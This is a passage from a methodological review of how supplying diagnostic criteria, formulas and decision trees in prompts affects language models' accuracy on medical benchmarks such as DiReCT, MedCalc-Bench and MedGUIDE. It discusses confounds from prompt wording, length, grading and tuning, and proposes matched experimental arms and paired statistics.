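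GPT-4's score with D\* was 0.186, not far from that. GPT-4 lacked the labels that a match requires, so this score doesn't show that it couldn't explain its diagnoses without the graph. G supplies those labels, and the step from D\* to G accounts for nearly two thirds of the rise from 0.186 to 0.645.

G and K contain the same labels, so missing labels can't explain the remaining rise from 0.481 to 0.645. The premises also show where each finding belongs, so a model that places the woman's breathlessness one stage too late in G can look up the right stage in K. It then follows the graph more closely, which is useful if a hospital wants its diagnoses to follow a guideline, but it may not understand the patient any better.

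The judge rejects vague reasons, which could also favour K. Because the prompt requires brief reasons, a model without the premises might well write "suggests heart failure" beside the NT-proBNP value and lose the match. A model given the premises can copy a complete statement, the same one the physicians worked from when they wrote the reference.

The published checks on the judge don't show how large this advantage is, because they all used output from G. In one of them, Wang and colleagues compared the decisions of the regular judge, Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 73% of Llama 3 70B's reasons and 81% of GPT-4's. Errors at this rate would largely cancel out in a comparison of G with K only if the judge made them equally often in both.

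Llama 3 8B's result is limited evidence that copied wording doesn't explain all of the gains. The model received the same premises as the others, but its Exp-com moved only from 0.325 to 0.327. Copying a sentence from the prompt takes little ability, so if that were enough to raise the score, the smallest model should have benefited too. It may have ignored the premises altogether, but the pattern fits better with the two strongest models using the premises to link findings to the right stage of the graph, and the judge's preference for complete statements adding an unknown amount to their scores.

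### Notes without the decisive finding

The premises had a clearer effect on the 73 notes that lacked evidence for the final diagnosis. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B on these notes both in their original form and with the finding the physicians had added.

| Accuracy on the 73 notes (%) | Original, G | Original, K | With added finding, G | With added finding, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
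| GPT-4 turbo | 32.8 | 26.0 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.3 | 21.9 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 27.3 | 23.3 | 41.1 | 46.5 |

With the premises, all three models did worse on the original notes but as well or better on the completed notes. Adding the decisive finding gave GPT-4 16 more correct diagnoses in G (from 24 to 40) and 24 more in K (from 19 to 43), so its answers depended more on that finding when it had the criteria, as they should. The differences between G and K are only a few notes per model, and all three models saw the same notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

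The explanation scores on the original notes moved in the opposite direction from accuracy. GPT-4's Exp-com rose from 0.242 in G to 0.467 in K, while its accuracy fell.

GPT-4 also stopped before reaching a final diagnosis in 13 of the original notes with the premises, compared with 7 without them. Wang and colleagues interpret this as caution, meaning that the model recognised that the evidence was insufficient and followed the graph. Some of the correct answers in G did rest on poor reasoning. In some notes, the best evidence GPT-4 cited for bacterial pneumonia was a cough, which is just as common in viral infections, so a physician would lose little if the model withheld the diagnosis.

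The remaining notes make this reading less comfortable. Subtracting the correct answers and the early stops from 73 leaves the notes in which GPT-4 went all the way to a wrong diagnosis:

| GPT-4 on the 73 original notes | G | K |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 24 | 19 |
| Stopped early | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 42 | 41 |

Adding the premises led to five fewer correct diagnoses and one fewer wrong one. Effective caution would have prevented more wrong diagnoses than correct ones. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1 point, an early stop 0, and a wrong diagnosis −c. Then G scores 24 − 42c and K scores 19 − 41c, so K scores higher only if c is greater than 5, meaning that a wrong diagnosis does more than five times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is plausible for a missed stroke but not for a mislabelled case of gastritis. The counts are so small that a handful of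 notes could change the result, and so could discounting the correct answers that rested on poor evidence. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 did.

Many of the wrong diagnoses began at the category step, where GPT-4 chose the wrong category for 28 of the 73 original notes in K. Even if all 13 early stops were among those 28, in at least 15 notes it applied the criteria for a disease the patient didn't have and found enough support to reach a final label. So the premises didn't reliably prevent the model from continuing after it had chosen the wrong category.

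Whether stopping was the right response also depends on why the finding was absent. Wang and colleagues suspect that MIMIC is missing some information, such as the results of the sputum cultures. If so, the physicians may have had evidence that the model didn't, and it was sensible for the model to stop before naming the bacterial cause. If the physicians made the diagnosis without a culture, as they often must, a model that requires one is less useful than they were. DiReCT scores an early stop as an error in either case.

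### Later uses of DiReCT

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have rerun DiReCT's four conditions with newer models or compared G with K under fully matched prompts. The code for *REACT*, the extension that adds legal cases, includes no new scores for the hospital notes. Other researchers have used the notes for different purposes.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, turned 100 DiReCT notes into a task in which a model writes out a diagnosis and its reasoning. They extracted a checklist of about 11 items from each reference and scored how well the model's text agreed with it. Eleven models scored between 15.1 and 46.0 out of 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first, and GPT-4o got 35.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 21.4, less than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which got 25.1. This odd ranking may mean that the score depends heavily on whether a model writes its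 answer in the expected form. Each model has a single score, so the results can't isolate the effect of supplied knowledge.

The most recent results come from a company that sells diagnostic software. In *System Health's Differential Diagnosis Algorithm Achieves Industry-Leading Performance*, Gangireddy and Fu (2026) converted 132 DiReCT notes into structured health records, leaving out notes with imaging data, and had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether free-form answers were clinically equivalent to the reference. The company's product, which relies on a medical graph, was right with its first answer for 68.2% of the records. They report that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they give no scores for those models in the text. Because the product and the language models are different systems, even a large gap between them wouldn't show what a graph adds to a given model.

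The closest thing to a test of added knowledge with a newer model is the MultiDx experiment on 50 notes. Deng and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 search the web and a database of about 13,000 published cases, then merge the resulting lists of suspected diseases into one ranking. They didn't use DiReCT's premises. Accuracy of the first answer rose from 29.3% to 33.3%, a gain equivalent to two notes out of 50.

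They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with a method called self-refinement, in which the model revises its own answer several times and receives no outside knowledge:

| DeepSeek-R1 on 50 DiReCT notes | Alone | Self-refinement | MultiDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 29.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct answer among the first ten | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.7% |
| Steps of the reference reasoning covered | 47.3% | 66.2% | 66.5% |

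With added cases and web pages, DeepSeek-R1 scores 11 points higher on its ten best guesses and 19 points higher on reasoning than it does alone. Self-refinement produces practically the same gains without either source. The extra rounds of work could therefore account for both gains, and the outside knowledge would then explain at most the two-point gain on the first answer.

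## How can the effect of the knowledge be separated from the effect of the prompt?

To measure what knowledge contributes, a tester can run the same model on the same note twice and change only the knowledge in the prompt. Let Y(k, w) be 1 if the model's diagnosis is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here k is 1 if the prompt contains the knowledge and 0 if it doesn't, and w stands for everything else about the test, including the instructions, the answer options and the grading. The effect of the knowledge under w is the average, over all the notes, of

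Y(1, w) − Y(0, w)

Many published comparisons change w as well. They report Y(1, w₁) − Y(0, w₀), which is the sum of two differences:

[Y(1, w₁) − Y(0, w₁)] + [Y(0, w₁) − Y(0, w₀)]

The difference in score between giving a model no knowledge and giving it the full premise graph is the sum of two effects, the effect of the knowledge and the effect of changing the prompt while leaving the knowledge out. For GPT-4 on DiReCT, the prompt change accounted for nearly all of the 53.7-point difference.

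A language model normally starts a new session with no memory of the last one, so a tester can give it the same note with and without the knowledge, and each note serves as its own control. Medical researchers usually compare groups of patients instead, because nobody can take a drug and go without it at the same time. The model may still answer the same prompt differently on different runs, since it usually draws its words at random. The outcome Y is then a probability, which the tester has to estimate by running each prompt several times.

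### What usually changes along with the knowledge

Listing the answer options can by itself raise a model's score a lot. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, diagnosis questions from two medical question sets, with and without the options. The options raised its accuracy from 59.9% to 82.1% on MedQA, but only from 19.3% to 23.2% on the harder MedXpertQA. The share of questions on which the model switched between right and wrong was similar, at 28% and 24%, but on MedXpertQA the gains and losses largely cancelled out. About 14% of answers there became right and 10% became wrong, compared with about 25% and 3% on MedQA.

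The number of model calls matters because each call gives the model another chance to reason or make a mistake. Even with one call per case, the amount of reasoning can differ. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) had a model solve mathematics problems either from scratch or after reading four earlier attempts. The output limit was the same, but the model wrote an average of 8,310 tokens from scratch and 1,737 after reading the attempts. Diagnostic criteria could shorten a model's reasoning in the same way. A tester should equalise the number of calls and the output limit, but report any shortening caused by the criteria rather than correct for it, because it is part of their effect.

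Formatting also changes scores. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, switching the option labels from lower-case to upper-case letters raised accuracy by about 6 points, and switching to numbers raised it by 5. Both increases are larger than any accuracy change the premises produced across DiReCT's 511 notes.

The wording of a prompt can affect results even when its meaning stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares rewordings of one prompt for labelling text. Rearranging the prompt's clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other versions, while swapping in synonyms moved them by only 3. The effect is larger when an instruction governs how the model uses the supplied text. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from the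 context got 0 of 147 answers right when the context consisted of true but off-topic passages. Without any context, it was right 83.7% of the time. The model failed with the passages because the instruction barred it from using its own knowledge. The closed-book prompt had to omit that instruction, which makes no sense without a context.

The last difference arises in grading. In one of Farmanfarmaian's comparisons, the model saw either four full earlier attempts or only their final answers, in cases where at least two of the four were correct. Full attempts seemed to help by 16 points when the grader took the first answer in each response, but by less than 1 point when it took the last answer in the same responses. The first answer was often an intermediate value that the model wrote before reaching a correct result.

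A strict grader of diagnoses could favour the knowledge-grounded prompt, because the model sees the benchmark's vocabulary in the premises. Grading for clinical equivalence reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Two clinicians who checked the automatic matcher that Li and colleagues used usually agreed with the matches it accepted, but considered many of the pairs it rejected to be close or vague matches.

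### Does length alone lower accuracy?

Adding knowledge makes a prompt longer, and the extra length could hide the benefit of the knowledge by lowering accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by inserting irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler. Moving the facts to just before the question didn't prevent the loss, so their position wasn't the whole explanation.

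The size of the loss varied widely between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 1.0 points from 82.4, while Claude 3.5's fell by 67.6 points from 82.2. These are old models, and newer ones may handle long prompts better.

Liu (2026) argues in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that the content of the surrounding text lowers accuracy more than its length does, at least when a model only has to find a fact. Small open models had to retrieve a four-digit code from a long text. One model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time when the code was surrounded by up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Its accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% when the neutral text was replaced with statements of the same form as the one it needed. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different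 code for the same item.

Liu also found that blank space is a poor substitute for neutral text. At 4,096 tokens, blank space cut the same model's MMLU score from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. Some of the loss that Du and colleagues attribute to length may therefore come from their unusual filler. However, beyond about 4,000 tokens Liu tested visible filler only on retrieval, so the results don't rule out that length itself lowers scores on reasoning tasks.

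The premises for heart failure in DiReCT take up only a few hundred tokens, so their length is unlikely to matter much. Length could matter for a whole library of guidelines, which might also contain two editions of the same guideline with different ejection fraction cutoffs. That kind of conflict hurt performance most in Liu's test.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can separate the two effects by testing several versions of the prompt, called arms, that build on each other. In the design below, every arm uses one model call, the same instructions and the same room for written reasoning. The grader accepts any clinically equivalent name and doesn't know which arm an answer came from.

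| Arm | Contents of the prompt | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note only | The patient's note | – | – |
| List | Note and answer list | Note only | The value of seeing the permitted names |
| Order | Note, list and procedural graph | List | The value of seeing the order of the diagnoses |
| Premises | The same as Order, plus the correct premises | Order | The total effect of adding the premises, including their length |
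| Placebo | The same as Order, plus premises of another disease, in the same form and length | Premises | The value of having the right premises instead of irrelevant ones |
| Altered | The same as Premises, but with changed thresholds | Premises | How far the model applies the numbers in the prompt |

Supplying the graph or premises for heart failure alone would reveal that the patient has heart failure. To prevent this, the tester can supply them for all 25 categories, which makes the prompt much longer. A simpler solution is to name the right category in every arm and test only whether the model can choose the final diagnosis within it. On DiReCT, this would require dropping the 92 notes from categories with a single final diagnosis, leaving 419.

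The altered thresholds help explain a null result. Suppose the prompt puts the upper limit for HFrEF at 30% instead of 40%, and starts the mildly reduced group at 31%. The invented 71-year-old woman has an ejection fraction of 34%, so a model that follows the prompt will place her in the mildly reduced group, while one that relies on memory will answer HFrEF. Only patients whose values fall between the old and new limits can show which rule the model used, and the tester should count how many answers match each rule.

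If the correct premises don't improve accuracy but the model's answers follow premises with altered numbers, the model evidently uses the premises and probably learned the correct ones in training. If its answers don't follow the altered premises, it may not be using the premises at all. GPT-4's accuracy on DiReCT hardly changed with the premises, and a test with altered ones could have helped to show why.

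The altered arm is also a positive control, a test in which the text should have an effect if the experiment can detect one. Farmanfarmaian built a different positive control, a set of problems whose answers were the sum of two numbers, each contained in a different wrong attempt. The model solved 76.7% of the problems with the attempts and none without them, which confirmed that the setup could detect a benefit from combining attempts.

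### What makes a good placebo

Farmanfarmaian's mathematics study also included a placebo for long context, which he registered before collecting the data for it. He used 220 sets of four attempts in which every attempt was wrong. In the placebo arm, he replaced them with attempts at other problems, matched for length. The model had four billion parameters, and its accuracy was as follows:

| What the model read | Accuracy |
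|---|---|
| Only the problem | 29.1% |
| The problem and four wrong attempts at it | 17.3% |
| The problem and four attempts at other problems | 12.7% |

Unrelated attempts, which served as the placebo, lowered accuracy by 16.4 points (95% interval 9.1 to 24.1). That was 4.5 points more than wrong attempts did, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the placebo, it would have been natural to conclude that wrong attempts mislead the model by pointing it toward a wrong solution.

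In the placebo arm, however, 104 of the model's 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of the other problems. The model had apparently copied from the irrelevant text, so length alone can't explain the loss. Farmanfarmaian points out that the total change always equals "placebo minus nothing" plus "real text minus placebo," whatever the texts contain. The second part measures the value of relevant content only if the two texts differ in nothing except relevance.

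Using premises about another disease as the placebo has the same weakness. A model given the criteria for asthma may look for asthma, which lowers the placebo score and makes the correct premises seem more helpful than they are. Comparing the placebo with the Order arm shows whether this happens. Adding an arm with neutral prose of the same length, such as a description of the hospital's visiting hours, would show how much of the harm comes from the medical content.

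A placebo can also do little or no harm. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) reports a test of a search system in which each passage had a label giving its place in the document. The placebo, shuffled labels of the same format and length, left the search score at 0.403 on one collection and lowered it from 0.117 to 0.109 on another. Correct labels raised the score on both, so the benefit came from the information in the labels.

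The sentence that introduces the knowledge in a prompt can itself confound the comparison. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares a minimal prompt with one that also carries a document of learned advice, and notes that the text around the document remains even when tuning has added nothing useful to the document. DiReCT's premises also come with introductory sentences, so the placebo arm should keep them word for word.

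### Crossing knowledge with wording

Matching the prompts gives the effect of the knowledge under one wording, and a different wording could give a different effect. In a crossed design, the tester runs every wording both with and without the knowledge. The accuracies below are invented:

| | Short instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 50% | 60% |
| With premises | 60% | 62% |

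The premises add 10 points under the short instructions and 2 under the detailed ones. The difference between these effects, −8 points, is the interaction. It could mean that the detailed instructions already lead the model to recall the criteria, so supplying them adds little. The average effect is 6 points, which is not the effect under either prompt. Comparing short instructions without premises to detailed instructions with them would show a gain of 12 points, more than the premises add under either wording.

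Interactions are harder to detect than average effects. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, asked four models 26 yes/no questions about a guideline on saving the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. They repeated each question at different times over three days, with and without the sentence "You are an experienced endodontist", and collected 3,744 responses.

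The role sentence appeared to help DeepSeek-V3 and hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrongly rejected 10.2% of the true statements with it and 3.7% without it. But the test for whether its effect differed between models gave p = 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For GPT-4o, the interval for the interaction ranged from odds about 80% lower to odds more than twice as high. The researchers attribute the non-significant result to too little data and don't claim that the models responded alike. The prompt contained no text from the guideline, so the study measures the effect of wording, not of supplied knowledge.

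### Counting the notes that changed

When two arms use the same notes, each note falls into one of four groups: right in both arms, wrong in both, newly right with the knowledge, or newly wrong with it. McNemar's test uses only the last two groups. If b notes are newly right and c are newly wrong, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the knowledge made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Here is the test for two invented results on DiReCT's 511 notes:

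| Newly right | Newly wrong | Gain | Statistic | p | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 | 4.5 points | 5.45 | 0.02 | 0.7 to 8.3 points |
| 160 | 137 | 4.5 points | 1.78 | 0.18 | −2.1 to 11.1 points |

Both results give 23 more correct diagnoses, roughly the gain of Llama 3 70B on DiReCT. The gain is statistically significant with 97 changed notes, but with 297 it is well within what chance could produce. Changes on that scale are quite possible. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a legal test on which 13 to 17 answers changed, up to 35% of the test set, while the number of correct answers changed by only one.

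Treating the arms as if they used different notes is also a mistake. At DiReCT's level of accuracy, such an unpaired test has a standard error of about three points, so it would fail to detect the gain of 4.5 points in both rows. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) criticises studies of long prompts for using unpaired tests, which assume independent samples and lose power by ignoring that the same cases recur.

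A design with six arms allows many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. The Holm correction, a common remedy, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, the p-value of 0.02 in the table becomes 0.10. Researchers should therefore decide before the experiment which comparison matters most.

In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) came close to the matched design with real medical data. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 656 photographs of skin lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Each model received every photograph four times, in separate sessions. One prompt didn't mention the patient's skin type. The other three added one sentence giving either the type recorded in the dataset or one of two wrong types. The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by its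 reaction to sunlight, and the dataset divides the scale into three groups, so a wrong label could be one or two groups off.

The correct label raised the share of right first answers from 23.0% to 25.3% for ChatGPT and from 31.6% to 32.6% for Gemini. No label had a significant effect in the main analysis. The odds of a better score were 1.16 times as high with the correct label as with none (95% interval 0.95 to 1.40), so a modest benefit is possible. The wrong labels also served as placebos, since they had the same form and almost the same length as the correct ones. However, a skin type is a fact about the patient, and a model might gain more from a diagnostic rule.

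In the results for cancers, comparing arms that contain different cases exaggerated the effect of a wrong label. Without a label, ChatGPT left the confirmed cancer out of its top three diagnoses for 50.3% of the 171 malignant lesions. With a label two groups off, it did so for 64.9%, but of only 97 lesions, because people in the middle skin group can't get a label two groups off. On those same 97 lesions, ChatGPT's rate without a label was 56.7%, so the true rise was about 8 points, not nearly 15. For Gemini, the rise drops from 12 points to 1 when the same lesions are compared.

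Within those 97 lesions, ChatGPT newly missed ten cancers with the badly wrong label and newly caught two (p = 0.043, McNemar's test with continuity correction). Gemini newly missed six and newly caught five. ChatGPT's result rests on only 12 lesions and was one of two exploratory tests, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on it. Bhagwat and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so some of the 12 changes may be random variation.

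### Why one wording isn't enough

A tester who uses 511 notes but only one prompt wording, then generalises to other wordings, makes a mistake similar to what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers test a few stimuli and generalise to all of them. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the term to prompt studies that treat a single response as typical of a prompt.

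Adding more notes to the test doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt wording. Suppose the benefit of the premises varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one wording, the estimate of the average benefit has an uncertainty of at least 4 points. With ten wordings, this part of the uncertainty falls to 4/√10, or about 1.3 points.

A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of variation together. For note i and wording j, a simple version is

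log-odds of a correct diagnosis = β₀ + β₁·k + aᵢ + uⱼ + vⱼ·k

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. As before, k is 1 with the knowledge and 0 without it, so β₁ is the average effect of the knowledge. The term aᵢ reflects how easy the note is, uⱼ how well the wording works in general, and vⱼ how much more or less than average the knowledge helps under that wording. Statisticians call aᵢ, uⱼ and vⱼ random effects because they treat the notes and wordings as samples from larger populations.

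*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends random effects for test items and prompts but fixed effects for the language models. Researchers usually choose the models deliberately and rarely want to draw conclusions about all possible models.

The dental study shows why repeated answers need this treatment. Güngör Us and colleagues gave each question its own random effect, and the variance of these effects was 6.7 on the log-odds scale. By the usual formula, about two thirds of the variation in correctness came from differences between questions. Asking one question 36 times therefore gives far less information than asking 36 different questions. The study used only one role sentence, so it can't show how another would have performed.

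The number of wordings a tester needs depends on the task. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), where models choose between pairs of items, prompt wording typically explains 1% to 20% of the variation. A handful of wordings may reveal that a result changes with the prompt, but it is too few to measure precisely how much. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives an example with simulated data and four prompts, in which the interval for the variance between prompts runs from 0.016 to 0.996, a sixtyfold range.

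### Should each condition have its own best prompt?

Using the same prompt for closed-book and knowledge-grounded systems can make the comparison unfair. The instruction "Recall the diagnostic criteria before you answer" is sensible in a closed-book test but pointless when the criteria are already provided. A hospital would write the best prompt it could for each system, so a comparison with identical prompts may test two systems that nobody would build.

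The alternative is to tune each condition's prompt with the same effort and compare the results. This estimates

Y(1, w₁\*) − Y(0, w₀\*)

where w₁\* and w₀\* are the best prompts that the tuning found with and without the knowledge. The prompts differ again, this time on purpose. The result answers a practical question, namely how much a team would gain by supplying the knowledge after doing its best without it. In the invented crossed example, choosing the better instructions for each row gives 60% and 62%, a gain of 2 points. That is the right number for a hospital deciding whether to maintain a database of criteria, but it doesn't reveal that the premises would add 10 points under the short instructions.

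Tuning prompts can change a comparison considerably. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that rankings of models with tuned prompts agreed only weakly with rankings based on default prompts, and that tuning sometimes lowered a score. Uneven tuning is worse. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of models that convert text into numbers for searching, reports that giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults was enough to change the ranking. The same problem arises when a researcher spends much longer tuning the knowledge-grounded prompt than the closed-book one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline "may not use optimal prompts".

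Equal effort in prompt tuning means using the same number of candidate prompts, the same tuning procedure and the same practice notes in each condition. The final comparison must use notes that were not used for tuning, because the best of many prompts will score well on the practice notes partly by luck. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), the best of 36 tuned prompts beat the original by 0.019 on a test of classifying online comments, less than the 0.027 gain that chance alone would have produced. DiReCT is small for dividing into practice and test notes, since some of its categories have only a few notes.

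Tuning could also add medical knowledge to the prompt of a closed-book test, which would then no longer be closed-book. For example, an automatic procedure given enough practice notes might add "an ejection fraction below 40% means HFrEF" to the prompt. Someone has to read the tuned prompts and remove any medical rules.

The two approaches can be combined with little extra work. After tuning, the tester runs both winning prompts with and without the premises, changing a phrase such as "use the criteria below" to "use any criteria below" so that it fits either case. The four scores give both the practical gain and the effect of the premises under each prompt. The differences between scores from the same prompt are the ones to rely on for measuring what the knowledge contributes.

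### What a paper should report

Güngör Us and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for reporting medical studies of language models that covers the choice of models, the test conditions, the outcomes and the analysis. A paper on supplied knowledge should also include:

- the full text of every prompt, with the differences between arms marked
- the number of notes that became right and the number that became wrong, for each pair of arms
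- the accuracy under each wording, including the worst
- the number of model calls, the average number of tokens the model read and wrote, and how many responses hit the output limit or had no readable answer
- the results under a second grading rule, and a check by physicians who don't know which arm an answer came from
- the number of notes that change when the researchers run the same arm twice
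- the comparison that the researchers chose in advance as the main one, and how many prompts they tried in each condition before settling on the final version

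## How much does the right rule help when the model is simply given it?

Giving a model the right rule usually helps a great deal on tests built around that rule. In three benchmarks where the prompt contained the correct formula or decision tree, most models gained 10 to 50 percentage points. In these benchmarks, the rule determines the answer once the model has the patient's values. In DiReCT, by contrast, supplying the premises changed no model's accuracy by more than 5 points.

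Each of the 1,100 test questions in MedCalc-Bench describes a patient and asks for one of 55 clinical scores. Answers calculated with an equation must be within 5% of the reference answer, and answers from a points system must match it exactly. Krohn-Grimberghe tested two mid-range models from Zhipu AI, with and without giving them the score's specification (its formula or points table, and its inputs with their units). GLM-4.6V answered all 1,100 questions, and its successor, GLM-4.7, answered a sample of 275.

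Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MedGUIDE*, turned 55 decision trees for 17 cancers into 7,747 multiple-choice questions about the next step in a patient's care, which is often a treatment rather than a diagnosis. The trees come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. The researchers tested 25 models on the questions alone and reported results for 17 of them with the relevant tree in the prompt.

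In the third benchmark, ClinGuide-MT by Huang and colleagues, a model asks for missing findings, with or without 59 decision trees in its prompt.

| Test | What the tester supplied | Model | Accuracy without it (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench | The score's specification | GLM-4.6V | 51.9 | 81.5 |
| | | GLM-4.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 |
| MedGUIDE | The tree for the case | GPT-4.1 | 64.4 | 77.5 |
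| | | o4-mini | 60.8 | 78.3 |
| | | Llama 3.1 70B | 56.5 | 76.9 |
| | | DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6 | 60.1 |
| | | Meditron-70B | 25.3 | 49.0 |
| ClinGuide-MT, three findings missing | All 59 trees | GPT-5-mini | 55.7 | 88.4 |
| | | Qwen3-4B | 32.2 | 78.4 |
| | | Qwen3-30B | 38.1 | 71.1 |
| | | gpt-oss-20B | 28.1 | 56.5 |

With four findings missing instead of three, the ClinGuide-MT models gained between 25 and 49 points.

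Li and colleagues highlight Meditron-70B, an older model trained on medical text. With the tree, its weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to questions with more options, doubled from 0.230 to 0.462. But doubling is easier from such a low start, and even with the tree Meditron-70B was less accurate than GPT-4.1 without it. The gains of 13 to 20 points for GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B better show how much a supplied tree helps a capable model. Thirteen of the 17 models gained more than 10 points. It is unclear why DeepSeek-V3, which started almost level with o4-mini, gained only half a point.

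Li and colleagues describe the improvements as "clear across most models" in the results section but as "limited", "with few exceptions", in the conclusion. The conclusion combines the results for trees supplied in the prompt with those of a second experiment, in which training on the trees hardly improved most models. For trees in the prompt, the numbers support the description in the results section.

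### Was it the formula or the new prompt?

Krohn-Grimberghe describes his open-book prompt as the original prompt plus the specification, but the templates he prints differ in other ways. The original describes the model as an assistant that calculates scores, includes an instruction to think step by step, and provides a field for its reasoning. The open-book version describes the model as a "clinical extraction assistant", omits the step-by-step instruction, and requires it to list every value with its unit before answering. GLM-4.6V's gain of 29.6 points therefore combines the effects of the formula and the other prompt changes.

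A third version of the prompt helps separate the effect of the formula from that of the instructions. It keeps the specification and adds a detailed procedure. The model builds a timeline of the patient's visits, takes values only from the first emergency or inpatient admission, converts the units, and then calculates. With this guidance, GLM-4.6V got 902 questions right instead of 896, a gain of 0.5 points, while GLM-4.7 fell from 235 right answers to 231. Because the detailed procedure added so little, the formula is a more likely cause of the first gain than the instructions in the second prompt.

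Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the specification accounts for nearly all of the gain. That is probably right, but he tested the guidance only on models that already had the formula. A model without the formula might benefit more from listing the values first. Testing this would require a fourth version with the extraction instructions but no specification.

The net gain of six questions could also be the difference between larger numbers of corrected answers and new errors. In one case, a 51-year-old man has a creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. GLM-4.7 used the first value, which doubles the estimate of his kidney function. The guidance contains a rule for this situation. Either such mistakes were rare, or the longer prompt caused about as many errors as it prevented.

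Without the specification, GLM-4.7 scored 36.0%, well below the 51.9% of GLM-4.6V, the model it replaced. Krohn-Grimberghe writes in a note that the reason is unclear and that he did not look into it. Both models could run Python, but he accessed them through different software, and elsewhere he suggests that GLM-4.6V may have used Python for its arithmetic without being told to. This would matter because GLM-4.7 without tools calculated 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192, and a few such errors can push an answer outside the 5% margin.

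If that explanation is right, the older model's baseline is the unusual one. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.8% on a Stanford leaderboard with direct prompting, close to GLM-4.7's score. Giving the formula to a model without a calculator could then raise its score by more than 30 points. But the specifications were Python code from the benchmark's repository, which may have encouraged both models to run code in the open-book condition. Part of GLM-4.7's gain of almost 50 points may therefore come from having a calculator.

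The audit also found about 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. Nine were errors in logic or formulas, such as a wrong coefficient for men in a kidney function equation. Others were coding mistakes. The misspelling "liver_diease" removed the points for liver disease from a chronic illness score, so the answer key was wrong for every patient with that condition. In a closed-book test, a model that remembers the correct formula is marked wrong on such a question.

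Krohn-Grimberghe scored the answers against corrected calculators "where applicable", but the specifications he gave the models came from the uncorrected repository. A model that followed its instructions exactly could be marked wrong where the key had been corrected, or marked right for reproducing a mistake that was still in the key. He doesn't report how many questions either problem affected.

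### How closely do the cases follow the rule?

The MedGUIDE cases come from the same trees that the models later receive. GPT-4o listed every root-to-leaf path in each tree, and 14 language models wrote patient cases to fit these paths. The answer options are the leaves of the tree. A model with the tree in its prompt has the phrases used to write the case, so it can often find the answer by matching words in the case to a path in the tree.

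Without the tree, the model has to guess which of several defensible treatments the network prefers. One case describes a 16-year-old boy with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose lung metastases are no longer visible on the scan after treatment. Without the tree, GPT-4.1 chose to continue chemotherapy and gave a reasonable argument for it. The tree's branch for a complete response in the lungs leads to "Consider WLI" (whole lung irradiation), and GPT-4.1 chose that when given the tree.

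Some questions give away the answer. The question about the boy ends by asking whether to consider whole lung irradiation. The paper's other full example, a leukaemia case, states that the team plans six cycles of arsenic trioxide and then asks for the appropriate next step, which is arsenic trioxide. If many questions are like these, the scores without the trees are too high, and the trees appear less useful than they are.

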